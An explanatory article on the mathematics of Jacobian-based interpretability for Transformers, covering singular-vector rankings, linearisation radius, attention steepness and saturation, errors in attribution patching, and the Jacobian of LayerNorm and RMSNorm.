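# Are Transformers smooth enough for Jacobian-based explanations?

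## What a Jacobian says about a model, and what it assumes

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), transforms them through dozens of layers, and ends with a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Each layer is a mathematical function, so we can ask how fast the scores change when a number in an earlier vector changes. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change.

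Researchers use Jacobians to rank the directions in which a model's internal vectors can change by how much each affects the output. Strictly, the ranking holds only for infinitely small changes. Swapping a word, or pushing an internal vector far enough to alter what the model writes, is a finite change, and over that distance the response may curve, flatten out or even jump. How well a Jacobian explains a model therefore depends on how smooth Transformers are over changes of this size.

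### The Transformer as a chain of functions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, write out the standard design in full. If X is the residual stream at all positions, one block of the model computes

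H = X + attention(norm(X))

X′ = H + MLP(norm(H))

and the model stacks many such blocks.

Attention moves information between positions. It scores each position's similarity to itself and every earlier position. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives a weighted average of vectors from those positions. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. Normalisation, applied before both attention and the MLP, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. After the last block, another normalisation and matrix multiplication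 produce the output scores (logits), which softmax turns into probabilities.

Tokens themselves are discrete, so there is no derivative with respect to a token. Calculus starts at the embedding vector.

### The Jacobian and its directions

Let f be any stretch of this chain, with input vector h. The entry of the Jacobian J in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th output with respect to the j-th input. For a small step s,

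f(h + s) ≈ f(h) + Js,

and Js is the first-order prediction of the output change. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe the Jacobian accordingly as the best local linear approximation of everything downstream of h.

What a Jacobian shows depends on which part of the model it covers. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the Jacobian from the input embeddings to the predicted distribution to score how much a prediction depends on each input token. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) uses the Jacobian from one layer to a later one. A direction that strongly changes the later layer may have little effect on the output scores, so the two Jacobians can rank the same directions differently.

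The ranking comes from the singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit directions v₁, v₂, … in the input space. J maps each vᵢ to a direction uᵢ in the output space and stretches it by a factor σᵢ, the singular value, so ‖Jvᵢ‖ = σᵢ. Because ‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv, the vᵢ are also the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, with eigenvalues σᵢ². "Jacobian eigendirection" here always means one of the vᵢ, not an eigenvector of J itself. Eigenvectors of J exist only when the input and output have the same dimension, and they need not be perpendicular. J maps each of them to a multiple of itself, which doesn't imply a large effect on the output.

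A singular value is thus the factor by which a small disturbance grows. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) convert it into a growth rate per layer, (1/T) log σᵢ over T layers, which dynamical systems theory calls a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. A singular value of 8 across ten layers means growth of about 23% per layer. They add that the Jacobian is meaningful only near the point where it was computed, a condition people often leave out when they use these numbers.

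### Two explanatory claims

People conclude from this decomposition that the output is most sensitive along directions with large singular values, and that directions with singular values at or near zero do not matter. A direction whose singular value is exactly zero is a null direction, which means the Jacobian predicts no change in the output along it.

Jacobian analysis was used on image models before language models. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) computed the top and bottom eigenvectors of JᵀJ for image-processing models and added them to photographs as distortions. If a model resembled human vision, the amplitude at which people notice a distortion should be proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the corresponding singular value of J. They measured this threshold by adjusting the amplitude until observers picked out the distorted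 picture 75% of the time. For VGG16, an object-recognition network, the distortions predicted to be least noticeable were generally easier to see when they were computed from deeper layers than from early ones. The distortions were finite in size, but the experiment compared the network with people, so a failed prediction could come from the network's unlikeness to human vision or from the linear approximation, and the results cannot separate the two.

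In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024), Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues applied both claims to Transformers in a single method. They marked a token as important when the largest eigenvalue for its embedding was large. In one example, where the model filled a gap with "ham", the most influential tokens were "pizza" and "cheese". They then moved embeddings along null directions to reach other inputs with the same output, and advised taking small steps. Small steps matter because inputs that share an output form curves, not straight lines, as *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) had shown, and a null direction is only the tangent to such a curve.

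Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) use a more careful version of the second claim in *Shaped SAEs*. They take a Jacobian averaged over many texts for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They call the 1,536 directions with the largest singular values "live" and the remaining 768 "quiet", and project out the quiet ones before further analysis. They warn that quiet directions need not be null, meaningless, or irrelevant in every context.

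### Jumps, kinks and steep slopes

How much a derivative can say depends on how regular the function is, and mathematicians distinguish several grades.

Continuity is the weakest smoothness condition. It means that a small enough step in the input changes the output by as little as we like. Where continuity fails, the output jumps, changing by at least some fixed amount under arbitrarily small steps. Lipschitz continuity requires a single number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the length of the step. The smallest such K over a region is the Lipschitz constant there. The square root is continuous at zero but not Lipschitz near it, because its slope grows without limit as the input approaches zero.

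Differentiability means that a Jacobian exists at every point. The activation function ReLU, which returns x for positive x and zero otherwise, is Lipschitz with constant 1 but has a kink at zero, where no single slope is right. For a differentiable function with one output on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant is simply the largest gradient norm found there, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out in their review. The last grade is a bounded second derivative, which limits how fast the Jacobian itself can change from place to place. (The grades form a strict ladder only on bounded regions. The function x² is perfectly smooth, yet no one K covers the whole line.)

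The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Luo and colleagues give a constant of 1/2 for softmax and 1/4 for the sigmoid curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), correcting earlier values of 1 for both. For a deep network, the product can be far larger than the true constant, because successive layers are rarely steepest at the same input.

A function can be smooth and still change so sharply that its Jacobian poorly predicts the effect of a small step. The sigmoid of 1000x has derivatives of every order, but it climbs from under 1% to over 99% of its height as x moves from −0.005 to 0.005, so it looks like a jump on any ordinary plot. At x = 0.05 its slope is about 10⁻¹⁹, so the first-order prediction is almost no change nearby, yet a step of −0.1 takes the output from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At x = 0 the slope is 250, so the predicted rise for a step of 0.01 is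 2.5, but the actual rise is about 0.5 because the output cannot exceed 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a standard dense Transformer, in which every token passes through all the weights, is real-analytic in its input embeddings. This means that around every point it equals its own power series, so all its derivatives exist. They prove this one component at a time. Matrix products are polynomials. Softmax is built from exponentials, and its denominator is always positive. Normalisation takes a reciprocal square root, which is smooth for positive numbers, and a positive ε keeps the quantity under the root above zero. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, as are quotients whose denominator is never zero. The remaining component is the activation function, and all 18 model families they surveyed use a smooth one such as GELU or SiLU, not ReLU.

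The theorem applies to dense models computed in exact arithmetic. It does not cover rounding or the routing of tokens to selected "experts", as in Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, and either can cause true discontinuities. That survey includes both models but covers only activations.

Explanatory methods tend to assume smoothness. Benfenati and colleagues cover it in a one-sentence remark, and *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), which scores the tokens in a model's written reasoning by their gradients, calls it a working assumption needed only to state error bounds. The assumption is correct for a dense Transformer with a smooth activation, but it guarantees little. The sigmoid of 1000x is also analytic, yet it rises from near 0 to near 1 within a very short interval around x = 0. The derivative exists everywhere, but how far from a given point it stays informative is an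 open question.

### How far the derivative reaches

Taylor's theorem gives a way to put a number on that distance. Take a unit direction v and a step of length t, and suppose the second derivative of f has norm at most L everywhere along the step. Then

f(h + tv) = f(h) + tJv + R, with ‖R‖ ≤ Lt²/2.

The prediction grows in proportion to t and the error bound in proportion to t². Their ratio, the relative error, is at most Lt / (2‖Jv‖), so it stays within a chosen fraction δ for every step up to

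t = 2δ‖Jv‖ / L.

The linearisation radius is the largest step for which the first-order prediction stays within the chosen error. The formula gives a lower bound on this radius.

Yan and colleagues note that the usable radius shrinks where curvature is large, as the L in the denominator shows. For a given curvature, the guaranteed radius is proportional to the numerator, ‖Jv‖, so it is shortest along the directions that the Jacobian ranks lowest. Along an exact null direction it is zero, because the predicted change is zero and any actual change is an infinite relative error. There one has to use an absolute tolerance τ instead. The output moves by less than τ as long as t is below √(2τ/L), so a claim that the direction does not matter is incomplete without a distance.

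By the same bound, a step along v₁ is certain to have a larger effect than an equally long step along v₂ if the steps are shorter than (σ₁ − σ₂)/L. For longer steps, this order may not hold.

For example, the Jacobian of f(x, y) = (3x, 0.1y + y²) at the origin is diagonal, with entries 3 and 0.1, so x ranks thirty times above y. The second derivative is at most 2, so for 10% accuracy along y the formula gives a radius of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.01.

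| Step length | Effect of a step in x | Predicted effect of a step in y | Actual effect of a step in y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.9 | 8.7 | 0.29 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.5 | 25.5 |

At a step of 0.01, the prediction for y is off by exactly the permitted tenth. At a step of 1, it is too small by a factor of eleven, but x still ranks above y. Beyond 2.9, y has the larger effect. The ranking was guaranteed only up to 1.45, half that distance, because the guarantee also allows for curvature along x, which this function doesn't have. The sign of the step also matters, since a step of −0.1 in y leaves the output unchanged. These errors occur even though the Jacobian is exact and the function has no jumps and isn't steep near the origin.

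Adding more terms of the Taylor series does not always improve the approximation. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) shows that if the logits change linearly along a step, the series for softmax is guaranteed to converge only for steps shorter than π/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the logits' highest and lowest rates of change. With two equally likely tokens, π/Δ is the exact limit. The paper studies parameter steps during training, but the calculation applies to any straight step along which the logits are linear.

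Checking a Jacobian against finite differences, the measured effects of small nudges, catches programming errors but doesn't show whether the Jacobian is accurate for much larger steps. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics application that ranks directions by the eigenvectors of an average JᵀJ, verifies its Jacobians this way.

The steps that matter, from one real text's state to another's, are also not arbitrarily small. Nikolaou and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 10,000 prompts that began with different Wikipedia passages and ended with the same unfinished sentence. The smallest distance between any two last-token states was 0.012 after the first layer, 0.265 halfway through, and 3.494 at the end. Whether these distances fit inside a linearisation radius depends on L, which can't be determined from the distances alone.

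Deliberate interventions are larger still. *Power Steering*, a blog post on the method of Ayyub and Strand, got its most coherent results from steps along right singular vectors that were 0.35 times the length of the residual stream vector. At the scales it used for steering, lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes shifted the output probabilities most. This doesn't by itself show that the linear approximation failed, because the Jacobian ended at an intermediate layer and the remaining layers could have reordered the effects. The post gives stronger evidence when it reports that many vectors shifted the probabilities under one sign and not the other. It measures the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the same for v and −v when steps are small, so a clear difference between them means that the step is too large for the linear approximation to hold.

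Even so, Ayyub and Strand found that the Jacobian's directions steered Qwen3-14B's answers nearly as well as directions from MELBO, a search that optimises the full nonlinear effect of a push of fixed size. MELBO had a modest advantage when they judged generated text. A Jacobian can evidently be good for finding directions with strong effects, even at a distance where its ranking of those effects is no longer reliable.

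## Attention: continuous, but with no fixed limit on its steepness

A dense Transformer has a Jacobian everywhere, but this doesn't determine how large the Jacobian's entries can get or how fast they change from one input to the next. In attention, both can vary enormously. A tiny change to one text can greatly alter a head's output, while a much larger change to another text barely affects the same head.

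### Three paths through one head

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. Each head multiplies each token's normalised residual stream vector x by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For a position with query q, the score of each visible token j is sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. A softmax turns these scores into weights pⱼ, and the head's output at that position is y = Σ pⱼvⱼ.

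A small change in the input can alter the values or the weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

dy = Σ pⱼ dvⱼ + Σ vⱼ dpⱼ.

The first term, the value path, averages the changes in the values using the current attention weights. It would be exact for steps of any size if those weights stayed fixed.

The second term needs the derivative of softmax. Because pⱼ is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, raising sⱼ raises pⱼ at the rate pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and lowers each other weight pₖ at the rate pⱼpₖ. Together these rates form the softmax Jacobian,

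diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and ppᵀ contains all their pairwise products. Multiplying it by a set of score changes gives dpⱼ = pⱼ(dsⱼ − m), where m is the weighted average of the score changes. A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than this average. Raising all scores equally has no effect.

Scores can change through the query or through the keys, so there are three paths in all. For the query path, *Echo* (2026) derives the exact Jacobian Vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)K/√d, where the rows of K and V are the keys and values. This is a covariance: it measures how far the attended values vary together with the attended keys. With only two visible tokens, and weight p on the first, it reduces to

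p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)(k₁ − k₂)ᵀ/√d.

The differences measure how far apart the two tokens are, and p(1 − p) measures how evenly the head divides its attention between them. If we double the distance and keep the weights the same, the Jacobian becomes four times as large. If the tokens are identical, the Jacobian is zero, because shifting weight between identical values doesn't change the head's output.

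### No single Lipschitz constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) relies on this growth with distance to prove that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. In the simplest case, every token is a single number, the score between tokens i and j is a·xᵢxⱼ for some constant a, and the output is the weighted average of the xⱼ. The derivative of the i-th output with respect to xᵢ has three parts: the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, multiplied by a (query path), the weight pᵢ (value path), and a term proportional to xᵢ (key path).

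When xᵢ is zero, all its scores are zero, so it attends equally to all n tokens wherever they are. The key term vanishes, and the derivative is 1/n plus a times the ordinary variance of the tokens. We can make this variance as large as we like by moving the other tokens apart, so no constant K bounds the derivative for every input. Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vectors and several heads, and show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't change the result.

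Three tokens at 0, r and −r, with a = 1, give an example of such a steep response. The derivative for the first token is 1/3 + 2r²/3, which is 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. For r = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 takes its output from 0 to 57.5, against a first-order prediction of 66.7. Moving it to 0.1 takes the output to 100, against a prediction of 667. The output is a weighted average of the tokens, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the steep stretch must be short. The output is continuous, but it goes from almost flat to very steep and back to flat, like the sigmoid of 1000x.

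### Bounds for tokens of limited size

The proof needs tokens of unlimited size, but the attention layers in a trained model never receive them. The vectors are normalised first, which keeps them within a radius R that depends only on the normalisation's learned parameters. A continuously differentiable function always has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, so the important question is how large that constant is.

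Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bounded it for one head and n tokens by

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where W_V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. For masked attention, where each position attends only to itself and earlier tokens, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. Either way the bound grows with the square root of the text's length.

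The square root comes from combining effects across positions. If all n positions attend mainly to the same token, moving that token a small distance moves each output by about the same distance. The combined length of n equal changes is √n times the length of one.

Castin and colleagues also studied what happens as all tokens grow while the text length stays fixed. Except on a set of inputs with zero volume, each position ends up attending to a single token, and the query and key paths' contributions to the Jacobian shrink exponentially. The Jacobian then approaches the value path's contribution alone, with norm at most ‖W_V‖√n. Kim and colleagues' token at zero is one of the exceptions. Larger tokens therefore make the steepest points steeper, but scaling up almost any given input eventually leaves its attention weights barely responsive to small changes.

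A second bound, ‖W_V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²), does not depend on the length of the text. It comes from treating the text as a distribution of tokens instead of a list. The exponential makes the bound too large to be useful in practice. Based on Castin and colleagues' estimates for two early Transformers, BERT and GPT-2, the exponent is at least in the hundreds, and e²⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁷. The square-root bound is far smaller for any real text.

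They then measured the largest singular value of single attention layers in both models, on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. For BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, it grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a text had to be sixteen times longer to double it. On inputs they built to be as bad as possible, it grew as √n. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew even faster than √n on real text, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors after normalisation. This is consistent with the bound, which assumes a fixed R, but it means we can't assume that real text is milder than the worst case. Current models also read texts much longer than 100 tokens.

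### Sensitive even when focused

The √n growth depends on how one measures a change. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) uses the largest change at any one position rather than the total over all positions. The resulting Lipschitz bound for inputs of limited size doesn't depend on the text's length. Converting between the two measures can introduce a factor of √n. When explaining a head's output at one position, a longer text therefore doesn't raise the worst-case bound, although the bound still grows with the square of the input size.

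Emadi's main result is an exact formula for how easily attention weights shift. If no score changes by more than a small amount δ, the total change in the weights, adding increases and decreases, is at most θ(p)δ to first order. (A softmax temperature other than 1 divides this by the temperature.) Here

θ(p) = 4 max p(S)(1 − p(S)),

where S ranges over all groups of tokens and p(S) is a group's total weight. The worst case raises every score in one group by δ and lowers all the others by δ. It is worst when each group has half the weight, which gives θ = 1. If one token has more than half of all the weight, θ is 4p(1 − p) for that token's weight p: 0.36 at a weight of 0.9 and about 0.04 at 0.99.

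The formula shows that a head becomes insensitive only when a single token dominates its attention. Attention can become more concentrated without making the head less sensitive. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are more concentrated than four equal weights, but θ is 1 in both cases because the tokens can be split into two groups with a total weight of 0.5 each.

Emadi checked this by training three GPT-2-style models of 774 million parameters for 2,000 updates. The largest attention weight rose on average from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median θ stayed at 0.995 or above in every layer and sampled checkpoint. In the middle layer, however, the 5th percentile of the estimated θ fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, and at these low-θ positions a single token's weight approached 0.9. The models were still very early in training, so positions dominated by one token may be more common in finished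 models.

A high θ doesn't guarantee a sensitive output, since attention weight can move between tokens with the same value. A bound by Yudin and colleagues (2025), which Luo and colleagues include in their review, has the same limitation. It uses the largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian at the actual weights, so it also tightens when one token dominates. But it doesn't account for whether the values differ.

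### Saturation

When one token dominates, attention is saturated, meaning small score changes hardly affect the weights. The simplest case has two keys. If the first key's score exceeds the second's by Δ, the first key's weight is p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). The slope of p with respect to Δ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at Δ = 0. The table shows what happens when a change in the input reverses the gap from Δ to −Δ.

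| Starting gap Δ | Weight on first key | Slope | Predicted change in weight | Actual change in weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | −0.39 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.42 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.14 | −0.96 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.005 | −0.999 |

At Δ = 8 the Jacobian predicts almost no change, but the head switches almost completely from one token to the other. The prediction gets worse as the gap Δ grows, and the linearisation radius shrinks. For an error of at most 10%, the gap can change by about 1.2 from Δ = 0, but by less than 0.2 from Δ = 8 towards the other key, because that key's weight grows almost exponentially at first.

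According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α). When the score gap Δ is 8, the losing key's weight is about 0.0003, and log(1/0.0003) is about 8, so the score has to change by roughly the whole gap. Until it does, the direction that would redirect the head looks almost like a null direction.

### Errors in attribution patching

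Saturation has practical consequences for activation patching, a standard way to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Large models have too many components to test each one this way. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching therefore replaces the measurement with a first-order estimate, the gradient of the output score times the difference between the two activations. One backward pass gives this estimate for every component.

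Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared attribution patching's estimates with real patching effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the patched activations came from the same prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large true effects. Patching many of these also changed the attention weights strongly, as expected if saturation caused the low ranks.

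Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly for a patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what follows it. In the two-key example, this multiplies the gradient with respect to the weight by the true change of −0.999 instead of −0.005. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs of the model, and it removed most of the serious misses among attention components. But it corrects only the softmax that the query or key feeds directly. If the patch also changes where heads in later layers attend, the estimate still treats those changes as linear.

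Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, which they call attention self-repair, in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose a head gives weight 0.5 to each of two tokens with the same value, and almost none to a third token with a different value. Lowering one of the two scores moves weight to the other token, so the output stays the same and the gradient for each score is close to zero. Lowering both scores far enough does change the output, because the weight then goes to the third token. Using fairly strict criteria, the researchers found on average 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

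*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes this as a saturated softmax gradient, which is only partly right. The softmax isn't saturated between the two equal tokens, where θ is 1, and the gradient for a single score is correct because changing that score alone has no effect. Saturation applies when both scores fall together. The pair then acts like one dominant key, and nothing changes until its lead over the third token is gone.

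Edin and colleagues respond by raising the softmax temperature to 2 in the backward pass only. This flattens the weights, so that tokens with little weight count for more in the gradient. They combine this with a change for normalisation and another for multiplications. On a benchmark that tests whether a selected set of connections reproduces a model's behaviour, the full method averaged 2.13, against 0.93 for ordinary gradients. The softmax change seems to contribute the least. In a related test of how well each method finds important input tokens, removing it usually made little difference, whereas removing either of the others often made the results much worse. With Llama-3.2-3B on yes-or-no questions, for example, the score stayed at 0.72 without the softmax change but fell to 0.49 or 0.47 without one of the others.

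The method is also less suitable for estimating what one component does by itself. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 such tasks. This is unsurprising, because the method is meant to estimate the effect of changing several scores together.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of attribution patching's error comes from curvature in the layers after the patched component, not from the nonlinearity at that component. Their evidence is strongest for MLP neurons, where the curvature of the activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response. They patched neurons, MLP outputs and attention heads, but did not compare their method with Kramár and colleagues' correction for queries and keys. A query goes straight into a softmax, so the local nonlinearity can still be the main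 source of error for queries.

They correct the estimate by adding the second-order term of the Taylor series. In Llama-3.1-8B, on a task where the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, this reduced the error on the five most important components from 19.8% to 8.4%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps, with a fresh correction at each, reduced it to 3.5%. In Pythia-410M, however, a single correction on the same task raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

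In the two-key example at Δ = 8, adding the second-order term changes the prediction from −0.005 to −0.048, still far from the true value of −0.999. Taking five steps gives −0.95, because some of the steps start in the region where the weight is changing. Zhang and Wang's warning score, which divides the second-order term by the first-order estimate, would still flag the problem, since it is 8 here and they treat anything above 0.3 as suspect. For a single softmax, exact recomputation takes less compute and has no error, so the stepwise method is mainly useful when the nonlinearity is further downstream.

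Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, actually patch a small sample of components and use the errors in those components' estimates to adjust the rest. On MLP neurons in models of 9 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the error by 11% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. For attention heads, they corrected each head's estimate using its typical error on earlier prompts. This made estimates of a head's average effect 75% to 79% more accurate on a fact-recall task, but it raised the error by 52% on the two-people task in one of the two models. The method needs no theory of where the errors come from, but it doesn't show whether a particular head is saturated.

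Relevance patching, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it, treats the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. This avoids the softmax gradient and its misleading slope, but also discards everything that queries and keys contribute.

### Saturation is the bigger problem

For explanations, saturation matters more than the missing global bound. Normalisation rules out the inputs that the proof relies on. Attention can still be very steep at some of the remaining inputs, but the Jacobian has large singular values there, so it marks the direction as important. It may exaggerate the effect, as when it predicted 667 and the output rose by 100, but anyone who tests the direction will notice. Saturation can instead hide an important direction. Kramár and colleagues make the same point about patching, where checking the top candidates exposes false positives, but finding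 false negatives requires checking everything else too.

Saturation produces false negatives because it gives a small singular value to a direction that can completely redirect a head's attention. This undermines the claim that low-ranked directions do not matter.

How often this affects results depends on the intervention. When *Whose Effect Is It?* replaced a model's whole state at a position with the state from another text, 90% of the effect remained with the attention weights frozen, so most of it did not depend on redirected attention. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who steered a model towards or away from refusing requests and found that freezing all attention scores reduced performance by only 8.83%. But when the paper trained a direction to have a strong effect, the part of that effect that bypassed the intended route ran largely through the attention weights at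 the position where the answer was read out. A trained direction can push a score all the way across the gap, even where swapping in a real state does not.

A near-zero singular value is therefore weak evidence that a direction is irrelevant to attention. It helps to check how far a step of the intended size would move each head's scores. If the step could raise a neglected token's score by about log(1/α) relative to the leading token's, where α is the neglected token's current weight, the head may switch to the neglected token even though the Jacobian predicts almost no change.

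## Normalisation layers: a near-singularity and a built-in blind direction

Attention in a trained model has a finite Lipschitz constant because normalisation divides each token's vector by a measure of that vector's size, which limits the size of the vectors that reach attention. This division also gives the Jacobian features unrelated to what the model has learned, including directions with a singular value of zero and inputs at which the output changes extremely quickly.

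### Deriving the Jacobian

The normalisation described earlier, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, is called LayerNorm. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides a vector x with d entries by its root mean square (RMS), again with the small constant ε under the square root. Both then multiply each entry by a learned gain γ, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned bias. Without ε and with every gain set to 1, RMSNorm is

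R(x) = √d x/‖x‖.

A small step dx changes the vector and also its length, which grows by x̂·dx, where x̂ = x/‖x‖. The quotient rule combines the two effects:

dR = (√d/‖x‖)(dx − x̂(x̂·dx)).

The Jacobian is therefore (√d/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ). The second factor removes the part of the step that lies along x and keeps the rest. *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang et al., 2025) gives the full decomposition, in which d − 1 singular values equal √d/‖x‖ and the remaining one, along x, is zero. For LayerNorm, the centred vector c (x minus its mean) replaces x, and the all-ones vector is a second null direction because adding the same number to every entry changes only the mean.

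RMSNorm maps x = (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.849, 1.131). Its Jacobian at x has singular value √2/5 ≈ 0.283 in the direction perpendicular to x and 0 in the direction of x. Doubling x to (6, 8) gives the same output and halves the nonzero singular value to 0.141.

The radial direction is an unusually strong null direction. Inputs that share an output usually form curves, but here they form a straight ray, so multiplying x by any positive number does not change the output.

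The map does curve in the tangential directions, because the output moves around a sphere. For a step perpendicular to x, the first-order prediction is off by 10% once the step is about a fifth as long as x. *Power Steering* uses a step 0.35 times the vector's length. If that step were perpendicular to the vector, a single RMSNorm with equal gains would put the prediction off by 17%. Doubling the length of x halves the sensitivity but doubles the linearisation radius, because the radius is a fixed fraction of ‖x‖.

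### The jump at zero, and what ε does to it

At x = 0 the formula without ε becomes 0/0, and no value assigned there would make it continuous. A vector one millionth of a unit from zero has an output of length √d, and the vector on the opposite side has the opposite output. Moving from the first vector to the second, a step of two millionths, therefore changes the output by 2√d, which is 128 in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

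LayerNorm without ε is discontinuous at every vector whose entries are all equal, because the variance there is zero. These vectors form a line, so even a long vector can be close to the singularity. According to Budzinskiy and colleagues' condition numbers, a small relative change in the input to RMSNorm causes at most an equal relative change in the output. For LayerNorm the factor is ‖x‖/‖c‖, where c is x with its mean subtracted from each entry, so if the mean is 100 times the standard deviation, a 0.1% change in the input can change the output by about 10%.

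With ε, RMSNorm divides by r = √(‖x‖²/d + ε) instead, and r is never less than √ε. The tangential singular value becomes 1/r. The radial one becomes 1/r times ε/r², a factor that *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives in an equivalent form. For ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the two-dimensional example gives:

| Input | Length of output | Tangential singular value | Radial singular value |
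| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 8) | 1.414 | 0.141 | 0.00000003 |
| (3, 4) | 1.414 | 0.283 | 0.0000002 |
| (0.03, 0.04) | 1.409 | 28.2 | 0.22 |
| (0.003, 0.004) | 1.054 | 211 | 94 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 316 | 316 |

The jump is now a slope of 1/√ε, or about 316. Close to zero, RMSNorm multiplies its input by a constant, so the blind direction also disappears there. For vectors of ordinary size, the radial singular value is small enough to treat as zero.

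LayerNorm is Lipschitz if its formula includes ε, as it normally does in models, but not if ε is omitted. This explains why two papers appear to disagree. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, omit ε and say that LayerNorm is not Lipschitz, because its Jacobian grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Kim and colleagues prove that it is Lipschitz, using a formula that includes ε. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) first assumes that inputs to normalisation stay a minimum distance from zero, then notes that ε makes this assumption unnecessary.

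The constant depends on how change is measured and where ε is added. For Euclidean lengths, Emadi bounds it above by the largest gain divided by √ε. Kim and colleagues measure the largest change in any single entry, and their bound, which they call loose, is roughly d times as large. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) adds ε to the squared length instead of the mean square, which multiplies the constant by √d. With d = 4,096 and gains of 1, this raises the constant from 316 to about 20,000.

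A finite constant of this kind is a poor guide to typical inputs. Emadi's bound for a complete layer includes the constant twice, once for the normalisation before attention and once for the one before the MLP. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the two together can contribute a factor of 100,000, whereas a token with an RMS of 1 would contribute a factor of about 1.

### Where real activations lie

ε changes the sensitivity of RMSNorm by more than 1% only when a vector's RMS is below about 0.022. Embedding entries often start training at around 0.02, so the RMS is most likely to get this low in the first layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found a few rare characters, mostly from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had stayed near their initial values. At an RMS of 0.02, the tangential singular value is about 49 times the gain, which is steep but well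 below the maximum of 316 times. Emadi points out that one would need to measure the ratio of gain to standard deviation for each token, but did not do so.

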